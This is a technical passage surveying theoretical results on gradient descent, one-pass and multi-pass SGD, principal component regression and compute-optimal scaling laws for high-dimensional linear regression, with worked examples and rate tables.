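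On the logarithmic spectrum, the ratio grows roughly as the logarithm of the head's size, so the failure is mild, but on the last spectrum it is drastic. The two spectra where the failure occurs are also the two that allow benign overfitting, because the heavy tail that spreads out the label noise also shrinks the signal.

When the condition holds and the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, GD is at most a constant factor worse than SGD, for every target and for every SGD step size up to 1/(4 tr(H)). The proof runs GD for about as long as SGD, with t of order N/log N. Over that time the head bias of GD also falls exponentially. GD has an additional error from the difference between the sample covariance and H, which is at most of order

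(D₁/N) Σ_{i≤k} λ_i w_i², with D₁ = k + γt Σ_{i>k} λ_i.

D₁ resembles the effective dimension D, except that the tail eigenvalues are not squared. The condition on the spectrum makes D₁ at most (1 + C)D, so the additional error is at most of the same order as SGD's variance. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − exp(−k/c) for some constant c, so it is weak when the head contains only a few directions.

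### Rates for power-law classes

Every power-law spectrum satisfies the condition, so GD is never much worse than SGD on such a spectrum. To see when it is much better, we also need to specify the target. The (a, r) power-law class contains the problems with

λ_i = i^(−a), a > 1, and Σ_i λ_i^(1−2r) w_i² ≤ a constant, r ≥ 0.

The first part is the capacity condition. The second is the source condition from the noise-free rates, extended down to r = 0, where it only bounds the signal's variance.

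The best possible rate follows from balancing bias against variance. Suppose a method learns the directions with eigenvalues above a cut-off κ and neglects the others. About κ^(−1/a) eigenvalues exceed κ, so the variance is of order κ^(−1/a)/N. The source condition limits the signal below the cut-off to order κ^(2r). The two are equal at κ = N^(−a/(1+2ar)), and the excess risk is then of order

N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)).

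This is also the minimax rate, meaning no estimator can do better on the worst problem in the class. The table lists each method's exponents under its best tuning, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | r < (a − 1)/(2a) | (a − 1)/(2a) ≤ r ≤ 1 | r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 2ar/(1 + 2ar) | 2ar/(1 + 2ar) | 2ar/(1 + 2ar) |
| Ridge regression | 2ar/(1 + 2ar) | 2ar/(1 + 2ar) | 2a/(1 + 2a) |
| SGD | 2r | 2ar/(1 + 2ar) | 2ar/(1 + 2ar) |

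Single-pass SGD underfits hard targets because its cut-off can't go below order 1/N. When r < (a − 1)/(2a), the ideal cut-off N^(−a/(1+2ar)) is lower than 1/N, and SGD leaves signal of order N^(−2r) unlearned.

Ridge regression saturates, meaning that its rate stops improving as the target gets easier beyond r = 1. A penalty μ shrinks every direction, including v₁, where it removes the fraction μ/(λ₁ + μ) of the target. The bias is therefore at least of order μ², even if the whole signal lies along v₁. Replacing κ^(2r) with κ² in the bias-variance balance gives the exponent 2a/(1 + 2a), the value for r = 1. GD doesn't saturate, because the fraction of the target it leaves unlearned along v₁ after t steps is (1 − γλ₁)^t, which falls faster than any power of 1/(γt).

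The SGD row applies to tail averaging and to the last iterate with step-size halving. Averaging all the iterates leaves a head bias of order 1/(γN)², as ridge regression does with μ = 1/(γN), and saturates in the same way.

For a = 2, SGD falls behind below r = 0.25:

| r | GD and minimax | Ridge regression | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
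| 2 | 0.889 | 0.8 | 0.889 |

If we ignore constants, SGD needs about 520,000 examples to match the risk of GD with 10,000 examples at r = 0.1, and ridge regression needs about 28,000 to match it at r = 2. GD's advantage over SGD requires more computation. At r = 0.1, GD's best training time γt is of order N^1.43, which means hundreds of thousands of steps, each over all 10,000 examples.

Other researchers had already established most of these rates in separate papers, under slightly different assumptions. Wu and colleagues derive all of them from their general bounds. They also give what they believe is the first formal proof that SGD can't improve on N^(−2r) for hard targets. In every class, at least one of ridge regression and SGD reaches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, so GD's advantage here is that it works for both easy and hard targets.

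### Principal component regression

Wu and colleagues left open how these methods compare with principal component regression (PCR). PCR computes the eigenvectors of the sample covariance, keeps those with eigenvalues above a threshold ρ, and runs ordinary least squares on the inputs projected onto them. It fits the signal along each eigenvector either fully or not at all, whereas ridge regression and GD fit a share that rises smoothly with the eigenvalue. For fixed inputs, Dhillon, Foster and colleagues showed in 2013 that PCR's excess risk is at most four times that of ridge regression. With random inputs, the sample eigenvectors differ from those of H, and PCR depends on them discontinuously. Wu and colleagues suspected that this might keep PCR from balancing bias and variance well.

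Kim and colleagues compare principal component regression (PCR) with all monotone spectral filters, which are methods that learn a share between 0 and 1 of the least-squares solution along each sample eigenvector, with larger shares for larger eigenvalues. Ridge regression and GD are both such methods. They show that, for every problem that meets their assumptions, PCR with the best threshold has an excess risk at most a constant times that of any such method, with probability at least 0.99. On some problems, PCR beats even optimally tuned GD and ridge regression by a factor of order √N.

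The assumptions are close to those of Wu and colleagues. The inputs have independent, light-tailed and symmetric components, the noise has mean zero and variance of order σ² given x, the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, and N is large enough. Part of the proof came from conversations with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Pro, and Kim and colleagues rederived and checked all of it.

PCR gains by fitting no noise in the directions it drops. For example, suppose N = 10,000, σ² = 1, and the covariance has one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.5. The target has length 0.1 and lies along v₁. GD can't learn v₁ without also fitting noise along the other hundred directions, and its excess risk is about 0.0015 at the best stopping time. The best ridge penalty gives about 0.0017. PCR with a threshold of 0.75 keeps only one direction and has an excess risk of about 0.0001. Half of that comes from label noise and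 half from the sample eigenvector not being exactly v₁.

PCR can be sensitive to eigenvalues close to the threshold ρ, so a good threshold matters. Kim and colleagues give two noise-free problems, the first with a large block of eigenvalues just below ρ and the second with a large block just above it. PCR makes no error in the second problem, but it does in the first, where it drops the block and keeps only an imprecise estimate of the leading eigenvector.

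The theorem doesn't cover one-pass SGD, which isn't a spectral filter. Like GD, PCR is incomparable with SGD. PCR has the same unavoidable bias from the tail as GD, so on the problem with the flat tail its excess risk is also at least of order N^(−0.2), compared with log(N)/N for SGD. For hard targets on a power-law spectrum, PCR is at least as good as GD up to a constant, so it beats SGD by a power of N.

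## Repeated passes over the same data

SGD can take any number of steps t by reusing the same N examples, so the cut-off 1/(γt) can fall well below order 1/N, the lowest that one-pass SGD can reach. The bias can keep falling, as it does for GD, but the label noise still comes from only N responses. On a power-law spectrum i^(−a), the variance is of order σ²(γt)^(1/a)/N, which grows with t.

The proofs for one-pass SGD also no longer apply when examples are reused, because the weights already depend on the label noise in those examples. The steps therefore follow the training error instead of the true risk.

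### The fluctuation error

The easiest scheme to analyse is sampling with replacement, in which every step draws one of the N examples at random, regardless of earlier draws. After N steps, about 37 per cent of the examples have not appeared, while others have appeared several times. In *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022) split the risk of this method exactly into the risk of GD and an additional error.

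Hold the data fixed and average only over the draws. The expected step from w_{t−1} is then

−(γ/N) Xᵀ(Xw_{t−1} − **y**),

which is exactly a GD step. Since it is linear in w_{t−1}, the mean of w_t is the GD iterate g_t with the same step size and number of steps. Write w_t = g_t + f_t, where f_t has mean zero given the data. The cross term vanishes, and the expected excess risk of SGD is

½ (g_t − w*)ᵀH(g_t − w*) + ½ E[f_tᵀHf_t].

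The first term is the excess risk of GD, and the second is the fluctuation error, which is never negative. So at the same settings, SGD with replacement can't have lower excess risk than GD on any dataset, averaged over the draws. Tuning SGD doesn't change this, because GD can use the same step size and stopping time.

If the model can fit every training example, we can also see where the fluctuation comes from. Let ŵ be the minimum-norm interpolator. Since it fits every label exactly, no noise term remains in the recursion:

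w_t − ŵ = (I − γxxᵀ)(w_{t−1} − ŵ),

where x is the input drawn at step t. Let Ĥ = XᵀX/N be the sample covariance and E_k the second-moment matrix of w_k − ŵ. The fluctuation error is then

(γ²/2) Σ_{k<t} tr[H (I − γĤ)^(t−1−k) Z_k (I − γĤ)^(t−1−k)],

with Z_k = (1/N) Σ_i x_ix_iᵀE_kx_ix_iᵀ − ĤE_kĤ.

Z_k is the scatter from random inputs, as in one-pass SGD, but with inputs drawn from the training set instead of the full distribution. As the weights approach ŵ, E_k shrinks and the random inputs stop adding new scatter. But when the model can't fit every example, the weights keep fluctuating. In the earlier example of estimating a mean with γ = ½, the variance of the weight around the sample mean settles at a third of the sample variance, however many passes SGD makes.

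### How step size and spectrum control it

For γ up to a constant multiple of 1/tr(H), Zou and colleagues bound the fluctuation error, up to constants and with high probability, by

[(log t/t) · (tr(H) log N + k log^(5/2)(N)/√N) + γ (log^(5/2)(N)/√N) Σ_{i>k} λ_i] · min(‖ŵ‖², γt‖**y**‖²/N).

The index k is free, so we can choose it to minimise the bound. The terms with √N account for the difference between Ĥ and H. Because of this difference, some errors that matter for new inputs can shrink slowly.

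If γt stays fixed, the bound is proportional to γ, up to logarithmic factors, so smaller steps bring SGD closer to GD. With a finite number of features and a fixed γ, the bound also tends to zero as t grows, and the risk of SGD tends to that of the minimum-norm interpolator. This limiting risk is low only for spectra that allow benign overfitting. The bound describes only orders of magnitude, since log^(5/2)(N)/√N is about 2.6 at N = 10,000 and drops below 1 only at about 330,000 examples.

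With a smaller step size, SGD needs more steps than GD, but each SGD step needs only one gradient, whereas a GD step needs N. Zou and colleagues compare the two methods for eigenvalues i^(−a) and a target with a random direction. GD reaches its best guaranteed rate, N^(−(a−1)/a), with a constant step size and about N steps, which take N² gradient evaluations. To match that rate with a constant step size, SGD needs γ of order N^(−1/2) for a ≤ 2 and N^(−(a−1)/a) for a > 2. The number of steps rises to N^1.5 and N^((2a−1)/a) respectively, so SGD uses fewer gradient evaluations than GD by a factor of N^(min(1/2, 1/a)). For a = 2 and N = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, GD takes 10,000 steps and 100 million gradient evaluations, while SGD takes one million steps and one million gradient evaluations.

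Their simulation used 256 features, 128 examples, noise variance 1 and a random target. The eigenvalues were i⁻² in one case and 1/(i log²(i+10)) in the other, and the step sizes were 0.2 and 0.02. SGD, averaged over 100 runs on the same data, had higher excess risk than GD with the same settings. When both methods were tuned to reach a given risk, SGD needed more steps but fewer gradient evaluations.

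Mini-batches offer another way to reduce the fluctuation. If each step averages B different examples, *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* shows that the sampling noise of that step shrinks by the factor

(N − B)/(B(N − 1)).

The factor is 1 for single examples, about 0.01 for B = 100 and N = 10,000, and zero for the full batch, where SGD becomes GD. The bias and variance of GD don't change with batch size. If the total number of gradient evaluations is fixed, the best batch size at each step is proportional to the square root of that step's influence, meaning how much of its noise remains in the final risk.

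### Why one pass can still beat GD

SGD with replacement never beats GD, but one-pass SGD does on the flat-tail problem from the comparison with GD. These results are compatible because the two versions of SGD follow different paths on average. The path of SGD with replacement, averaged over draws from a fixed dataset, follows the gradient of the training error. One-pass SGD uses a fresh example at every step, so its path, averaged over datasets, follows the gradient of the true risk.

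The difference already shows within N steps. Take the earlier flat-tail example with N = 10,000 and λ₁ = 20/N. With γ = 1/4, one-pass SGD leaves on average the fraction

(1 − γλ₁)^N ≈ e^(−5) ≈ 0.7 per cent

of the target unlearned. SGD with replacement uses the same step size and the same number of steps, but its average path is that of GD, which leaves 5.3 per cent.

### Hard problems need several passes

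Single-pass SGD is suboptimal on hard targets because one pass gives it too few steps. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, proved that repeated passes can fix this. They sample with replacement, use the constant step size γ = 1/(4R²) and average the iterates, assuming bounded inputs and responses. For a power-law spectrum with exponent a and a target with source exponent r, they call a problem hard if r < (a − 1)/(2a).

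Their proof bounds the risk of GD and the distance between SGD and GD separately. It also uses the input condition from the noise-free rates, that ‖H^(−q/2)x‖² is bounded. If (1 − q)a < 1 + 2ar < a, then about N^(a/(1+2ar)) steps give an excess risk of order

N^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), compared with N^(−2r) for one pass.

The number of passes is of order N^((a−1−2ar)/(1+2ar)), so it grows with the dataset. For the most regular inputs, q is close to 1 − 1/a and the condition holds on essentially every hard problem. For less regular inputs, with (1 − q)a ≥ 1 + 2ar, the proved rate is N^(−2r/(1−q)), which still improves on one pass whenever q > 0. In this setting, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues know their rate to be optimal only if 2r ≥ 1 − q.

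They tested the step counts on artificial data with 100 to 1,000 examples, averaging over 100 repetitions. With r = 1/(2a), the theory predicts that one pass is enough for a = 1.5 and a = 2, and that the best number of steps grows as N^1.25 for a = 2.5 and N^1.5 for a = 3. The measured values closely matched these predictions, and the scaling was the same when SGD went through the data in a fixed or reshuffled order.

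Linear regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave weaker evidence. The best number of passes grew with the number of examples, and the estimates a = 1.7 and r = 0.18 put the problem just inside the hard class, whose boundary is at r = 0.21. But for these values the formula predicts only about 30 per cent more passes for a hundred times as much data, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

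### How much repeated data is worth

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, proved matching upper and lower bounds. They assume Gaussian inputs, eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−a) with a > 1, and a random target whose components are uncorrelated and satisfy

E[λ_i(v_iᵀw*)²] = i^(−b), with b > 1.

A larger b means an easier target. Except in the boundary case, b corresponds to 1 + 2ar, so hard problems are those with b < a. The method samples with replacement, halves the step size during the run and returns the last iterate. Lin and colleagues also limit the model to M random combinations of the features, which adds an error of order M^(1−b). The rates below are for M large enough that this error is negligible.

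For b ≤ a, the excess risk after t steps is of order t^(−(b−1)/a), ignoring logarithms, as long as t is at most about N^(a/b). One-pass SGD on t fresh examples has the same rate. Reusing examples therefore works as well as drawing fresh ones, up to a constant factor, for the first N^(a/b−1) passes. After those passes, the excess risk reaches N^(−(b−1)/b), and further steps would increase the variance more than they reduce the bias.

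The next table shows the case a = 2 with N = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of fresh examples that one-pass SGD would need to match the best multi-pass result.

| b | Rate for one pass | Best rate with repeats | Useful passes | Fresh examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | N^(−0.10) | N^(−0.17) | 464 | 4.6 million |
| 1.5 | N^(−0.25) | N^(−0.33) | 22 | 215,000 |
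| 2 | N^(−0.50) | N^(−0.50) | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2.5 | N^(−0.60) | N^(−0.60) | 1 | 10,000 |

For a < b < a + 1, one tuned pass already reaches N^(−(b−1)/b), so repetition doesn't improve the rate.

The fluctuation error doesn't cancel the gain on hard problems. Lin and colleagues prove that it is of order γ(γt)^(1/a−1), up to logarithms, as long as γt is at most of order N. When b ≤ a, the unlearned signal falls no faster than this, as (γt)^(−(b−1)/a), so it dominates even with a step size as large as 1/log N. The random target that Zou and colleagues study corresponds to b = a, where about N steps are enough if the step size decays. In their analysis, SGD needs N^1.5 steps or more because it keeps the step size constant and returns the last iterate.

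Lin and colleagues ran simulations with 10,000 features, M = 1,000, a = 2 and b = 1.5, and the fitted exponents were close to the predicted −0.25 and −0.33. Each pass in these simulations went through the whole dataset instead of drawing samples with replacement. The theorem doesn't cover this scheme, but the results suggest that the same rates hold for it.

### Epochs without replacement

In practice, engineers usually shuffle the examples and use each one once before starting again. Each pass is an epoch. Sampling this way is harder to analyse because the draws within an epoch depend on each other.

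For the training error, Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, settled a long-standing question by proving that a fresh shuffle in every epoch is never worse in rate than drawing with replacement. Let w̃ minimise the training error, let G be the mean squared length of the single-example gradients at w̃, and let ‖x_i‖² ≤ R². After K epochs, the average iterate exceeds the minimum training error by at most order

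‖w₀ − w̃‖²/(γNK) + γG · min(1, γNR²)

for every step size up to 1/(6R²). The known bound for sampling with replacement has 1 in place of the minimum. Earlier results for shuffling required γ to be at most of order 1/(NR²), far below the step sizes in common use. If the model can fit every example, G is zero and the two bounds coincide, so in the overparameterised case the theorem shows no advantage for shuffling. It also says nothing about the error on new data.

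Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, did analyse the error on new data. They ask how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match K shuffled epochs, with the best constant step size in each case and the last iterate as output. With a fixed number of features and a smallest eigenvalue λ_d above zero, they prove that the answer is close to K while K is much smaller than log N. For much larger K, it levels off at

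tr(H) log(N)/(4dλ_d).

If all eigenvalues are equal, this is only about 3.5 for a million examples. The proof also requires K to be at most of order N^0.1.

The factor of log N comes from choosing the last iterate as the output. A single pass has to balance fast early progress against the last iterate's noise floor, which raises the risk by a factor of log N. Many epochs bring the risk down to dσ²/(2N), but averaging the iterates achieves this in one pass when N is large. Yan and colleagues also note that with a decaying step size, the gain from repeated passes is at most of order λ₁/λ_d, however large N is.

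In their other example, the gain from repetition doesn't depend on the noise floor. The inputs are one-hot and the labels have no noise. Feature i appears with probability proportional to i^(−p), and its squared size is i^(−s). One pass learns roughly N^(1/(p+s)) features well, but roughly N^(1/p) features appear in the data. With repeated passes, SGD can learn the features in between, and the gain grows in proportion to K until K reaches the order of N^(s/p). After that, the remaining error comes from features that never appeared. In a simulation with p = 3.5 and s = 1, the measured exponent was 0.279, compared with a predicted 0.286.

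Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. Repeated data was nearly as good as fresh data for about five epochs, and larger datasets could be repeated more times before the benefit declined. In an earlier formula, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that the value of repetition doesn't depend on dataset size.

Wu and colleagues observe that, for linear regression in general, well-tuned shuffled SGD is never worse than one-pass SGD or GD. It is one-pass SGD if it stops after one epoch, and it approaches GD if it takes tiny steps over many epochs. Matching the better method requires choosing the right settings. On the flat-tail problem, for example, a second epoch with γ still at 1/4 would raise the unlearned fraction of the target from 0.7 per cent to about 5 per cent. Wu and colleagues leave open whether shuffled SGD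 can beat both methods by a power of N on some problem, and whether there is a still better way to reuse data.

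## Exact risk curves and scaling laws

The bounds so far show how the risk scales, but only at the end of a run and only up to large constant factors. For Gaussian inputs and many other kinds of high-dimensional data, equations give the risk at every step, including the constants. These equations also lead to scaling laws, which are formulas for how the risk falls as the model and the dataset grow.

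### An equation for the whole curve

For one-pass SGD on Gaussian inputs, the recursion of Meterez and colleagues already contains the whole curve. Let L_t be the expected risk after t steps, including the unavoidable σ²/2, and let m_{t,i} again be the expected squared error along v_i. Fresh label noise and scatter from random inputs together add an amount proportional to the current risk:

m_{t,i} = q_i m_{t−1,i} + 2γ²λ_i L_{t−1}, with q_i = 1 − 2γλ_i + 2γ²λ_i².

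Unrolling this recursion, multiplying by λ_i/2 and summing over the directions gives

L_t = F_t + Σ_{s<t} K_{t−1−s} L_s,

where F_t = σ²/2 + ½ Σ_i q_i^t λ_iδ_i² and K_u = γ² Σ_i q_i^u λ_i².

Equations in which the present value depends on a weighted sum of all past values are called Volterra equations. Here, F_t is close to the risk of descent on the true gradient, and the sum adds the effect of noise. Each step disturbs the weights in proportion to the current risk, and K_u is the part of that disturbance that remains after u more steps.

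The K_u sum to κ, which appears in the earlier formula for the last iterate's noise floor. The stability condition κ < 1 therefore means that each disturbance adds less risk in total than the risk that caused it.

### The high-dimensional limit

SGD is harder to describe when it reuses a fixed dataset. If e_i is the current residual of example i, the noise in a step depends on the matrix (1/N) Σ_i e_i² x_ix_iᵀ, which gives more weight to badly fitted examples. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) showed in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* that in high dimensions one can replace this matrix with the average squared residual times the sample covariance Ĥ. SGD then has the same risk curves as a stochastic differential equation called homogenised SGD, even when the step size is not small.

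Let L̂_t be the training error after t steps, halved and averaged over the examples, and let g_t be the gradient-flow solution on the same data after time γt. In the limit, with no ridge penalty, the training error and the risk follow

L̂_t = L̂(g_t) + γ² ∫₀ᵗ tr(Ĥ² e^(−2γ(t−s)Ĥ)) L̂_s ds,

L_t = L(g_t) + γ² ∫₀ᵗ tr(HĤ e^(−2γ(t−s)Ĥ)) L̂_s ds.

The structure is the same as in the one-pass equation. The first term comes from gradient flow, and the integral adds the noise from past steps. The size of that noise depends on the training error, even in the equation for new data.

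The theorem covers a fixed number of epochs, with N between d^ε and d^(1/ε) for some ε > 0. SGD's risk then stays within about d^(−ε/2) of the equation's solution, except with probability smaller than any power of 1/d. The main conditions are that the examples look like unstructured random data, with no example dominating an eigenvector of XXᵀ, and that the largest eigenvalue of Ĥ is a vanishing share of its trace. A fixed power-law spectrum violates the last condition. With eigenvalues i⁻², for example, the largest makes up 61 per cent of the trace. The equation can still be a good approximation for such a spectrum. In the worked example, the equation's one-pass version gives a noise floor of 0.045σ² instead of 0.049σ².

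Paquette and colleagues also compared the equations with single runs of SGD that used 6,000 random features to separate cars from planes in CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic images. The predicted curves matched the runs for both finite datasets and one-pass SGD. Physicists derive similar equations with dynamical mean-field theory, which comes from the study of disordered magnets, as *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) recounts.

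### Conditioning or regularisation?

The integral in the equation for L_t is never negative, so SGD's risk is at least that of gradient flow after the same training time. Paquette and colleagues conclude that the noise in SGD provides no implicit regularisation in this setting. The argument also applies to test data from a different distribution if the test risk is convex. This argument is the continuous-time counterpart of the exact split of risk into GD risk and fluctuation error for SGD with replacement.

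The equations also show how much the noise costs. With a constant step size, after long training, the extra risk is

(γ/2) tr(H) L̂_∞, where L̂_∞ = L̂(g_∞)/(1 − γ tr(Ĥ)/2),

provided that Ĥ has full rank. For example, take 1,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features with tr(H) = 1, N = 10,000 and σ² = 1. Least squares has an excess risk of 0.056. SGD adds 0.15 to this at γ = 0.5 and 0.012 at γ = 0.05. The extra risk disappears if the step size shrinks to zero slowly enough or, like the fluctuation error, if the model can fit every example.

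The advantage they find for SGD is speed. One GD step needs N gradients, and its length is limited to the order of 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Ĥ. For the same N gradients, SGD takes N steps with a length of order 1/tr(Ĥ). An epoch of SGD therefore covers about

Nλ_max/tr(Ĥ)

times as much training time as a GD step. With eigenvalues i⁻² and N = 10,000, this is a factor of about 6,000. Paquette and colleagues call the effect implicit conditioning, because SGD's convergence depends on the average eigenvalue where that of GD depends on the largest.

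Momentum makes GD a stronger competitor. If λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Ĥ, the number of epochs SGD needs, relative to GD with optimal momentum, is roughly

(tr(Ĥ)/(Nλ_min)) / √(λ_max/λ_min).

For uncorrelated Gaussian features, this ratio is r/|1 − r|, where r = d/N. SGD is faster if there are more than twice as many examples as features, and otherwise momentum is faster. The image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-5M have a few very large eigenvalues, and by this ratio SGD is generally faster on them and on random features computed from them. If every example has its own one-hot feature, an epoch of SGD is equivalent to one GD step, so SGD is no faster than plain GD.

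Zou and colleagues credit SGD with implicit regularisation, and Paquette and colleagues find that the noise in the gradients doesn't regularise. Both claims are correct, because the regularisation Zou and colleagues describe comes from stopping after a limited number of steps. Gradient flow stopped at the same time has it too, so it cancels out when Paquette and colleagues compare the two methods.

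The comparison with gradient flow on the training data is not enough to judge one-pass SGD, which can beat GD by a power of N on problems whose spectrum has a long, flat tail. Paquette and colleagues prove that SGD with replacement approaches one-pass SGD as N grows, but only over a fixed number of steps. They expect the two to differ after about N steps, because sampling with replacement has by then missed many of the examples. One-pass SGD's advantage on the flat-tail problem appears at exactly that point. Even on this problem, noise makes one-pass SGD do worse than descent on the true gradient would.

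The speed advantage also makes experiments hard to interpret, because under a fixed computing budget SGD may reach a lower test error than GD simply by training further. Measuring a regularising effect of the noise requires comparing the methods at equal training time (γ times the number of steps).

### From the sample covariance to the true one

The equations for repeated passes still contain Ĥ, which is random. A deterministic equivalent replaces functions of Ĥ by functions of H that are accurate in high dimensions. The basic one is

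μ(Ĥ + μI)⁻¹ ≈ κ(H + κI)⁻¹, with κ = μ + (κ/N) Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

With μ = 0, the second formula is the equation for the interpolator's effective penalty in the work of Mallinar and colleagues.

One such replacement isn't enough for the risk of gradient flow on new data. Without label noise, its excess risk after training time τ is

½ (w₀ − w*)ᵀ e^(−τĤ) H e^(−τĤ) (w₀ − w*).

Each exponential is an integral of inverses (Ĥ + μI)⁻¹ over imaginary values of μ. Since H stands between two random matrices and doesn't commute with them, the calculation requires the product of two inverses at different penalties μ and μ′. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, derived the general rule. For this case it gives

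μμ′ (Ĥ + μI)⁻¹ H (Ĥ + μ′I)⁻¹ ≈ κκ′ (H + κI)⁻¹ H (H + κ′I)⁻¹ / (1 − v),

with v = (1/N) Σ_i λ_i²/((λ_i + κ)(λ_i + κ′)).

Replacing each inverse separately would omit the division by 1 − v. For the interpolator on a spectrum i⁻², v is ½, so this division doubles the risk.

With this rule, Atanasov and colleagues calculate the combined effect of a finite dataset, a finite number of random features and SGD noise. Earlier work had treated at most two of these at once. One-pass SGD with random features needs only a single inverse, because there is no finite training set. Their derivation uses diagrammatic methods from physics and takes the Volterra equation from earlier work.

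### One pass with a limited model

Large neural networks often follow a scaling law in which the reducible error is a power of the model size plus a power of the data size. Standard theory also predicts a variance error that grows with the model, and fitted scaling laws show no sign of it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, explained this with a linear model that sees only M random combinations of the features. The inputs are Gaussian with eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−a), a > 1, and the target has an independent random weight of variance 1 along each eigenvector. After one pass of SGD over N examples with a halving step size, the excess risk is of order

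M^(−(a−1)) + N^(−(a−1)/a),

if N stands for N/log N and the initial step size is constant. For averaged SGD the same law holds without the logarithm.

Both exponents follow from the cut-off argument. The signal along v_i has an expected variance of λ_i. A model with M random features can represent roughly the first M eigenvectors, so it misses a signal of

Σ_{i>M} i^(−a) ≈ M^(−(a−1))/(a − 1).

SGD learns roughly the first k* directions, with k* ≈ (γN)^(1/a). The unlearned signal is the same sum starting from k*, which is of order k*^(−(a−1)) = (γN)^(−(a−1)/a). The smaller of M and k* determines the risk.

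The variance error is of order σ² min(M, k*)/N. It grows with the model only until M reaches k*, because SGD hardly uses the remaining capacity. Up to that point M^a is at most γN, so M/N is at most of order M^(−(a−1)), which is the order of the missing signal. Beyond k*, the variance stays at k*/N, which is γ times the order of the unlearned signal. For large M and a constant step size, the two errors therefore fall at the same rate. This follows from the formulas of Lin and colleagues, although they describe the variance as strictly of lower order. In both ranges of M, a larger model does not raise the order of the risk.

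The next table uses the worked example, with a = 2, γ = 0.101, N = 10,000, σ² = 1 and averaged output. For simplicity, the model uses the M leading features instead of random combinations.

| Model size M | Missing signal | Unlearned signal | Variance error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0476 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.048 |
| 31 | 0.0159 | 0.0034 | 0.0011 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0106 | 0.0012 | 0.017 |
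| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0149 | 0.0012 | 0.017 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.0154 | 0.0012 | 0.017 |

Beyond about 100 features, a larger model neither helps nor hurts. The classical formula Mσ²/(2N) would give a variance error of 0.05 at M = 1,000, forty times the actual value. Random combinations of features need a larger M than the leading features to reach the same accuracy. By the deterministic equivalent, the signal they miss is about π²/(8M), or 0.012 at M = 100, two and a half times what the leading features miss.

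Lin and colleagues tested the law in simulations with γ = 0.1 and noise variance 1, averaging over 1,000 random targets and feature combinations. For a = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, compared with predictions of 0.50 and 0.33. For a = 2, they were 1.07 and 0.49, compared with predictions of 1.0 and 0.5.

The result also extends to the targets from the analysis of data reuse, whose signal along v_i has an expected variance of i^(−b). For 1 < b < a + 1, the missing signal is of order M^(−(b−1)) and the unlearned signal of order N^(−(b−1)/a). On easy targets (b > a), a larger model can raise the risk somewhat if the step size isn't tuned. Ignoring constants, with a = 2, b = 2.5, N = 10,000 and a constant step size, the risk is about 0.008 at M = 40 but 0.011 from M = 100 onwards. A step size of order N^(a/b−1) keeps the risk at about 0.008 for every larger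 M.

### How to divide a computing budget

One pass over N examples with M weights takes on the order of C = MN operations. For b ≤ a and a fixed C, the best choice of M is the number of directions that SGD can learn, which is about N^(1/a). This gives M of order C^(1/(a+1)) and N of order C^(a/(a+1)). For a = 2 and C = 10¹², the model should have about 10,000 weights and be trained on about 100 million examples.

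Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, found that this rule covers only some problems. They study the same kind of model with noise-free labels, a constant step size and the last iterate. Solving its Volterra equation in the limit of large M gives a risk with four parts. Converted to the exponents a and b, for a > 1, these are:

| Part of the risk | Order | Cause |
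|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | M^(−min(b−1, a)) | the model can't represent the whole target |
| Unlearned signal | N^(−(b−1)/a) | SGD has had too few steps |
| Distorted features | M⁻¹ N^(−1+1/a), only if b > a + 1 | random features spread part of the leading signal over slow directions |
| SGD noise | N^(−2+1/a) | random inputs scatter the remaining error |

The last exponent, 2 − 1/a, is the limit that Berthier and colleagues found for noise-free SGD with regular inputs. Lin and colleagues' law has terms only for the missing and the unlearned signal, so the two analyses give the same best model size only where these terms dominate, a region that Paquette and colleagues call Phase Ia.

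| Phase | Target | Best M | Excess risk | Best M for a = 2, C = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | b < a + 1 | C^(1/(a+1)) | C^(−(b−1)/(a+1)) | 10,000 |
| II | a + 1 < b < 2a | C^((b−a)/b) | C^(−(b−1)/b) | 140,000 at b = 3.5 |
| III | b > 2a | C^(1/2) | C^(−1+1/(2a)) | 1,000,000 |

In Phase Ia, it is best to train each model until it has almost reached its limit. In Phases II and III, training should stop earlier, when the distorted features begin to dominate, because progress then becomes so slow that a larger model would make better use of the computation. SGD noise affects the best choice only in Phase III, where a different algorithm could improve the exponent.

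The remaining phases have a < 1, so the sum of the eigenvalues grows with the number of features and the largest stable step size shrinks. These phases are Phase IV and two more variants of Phase I, and dividing Phase IV in two gives the "4+3" of the title. In several phases, including III, the best M is proportional to √C regardless of a and b.

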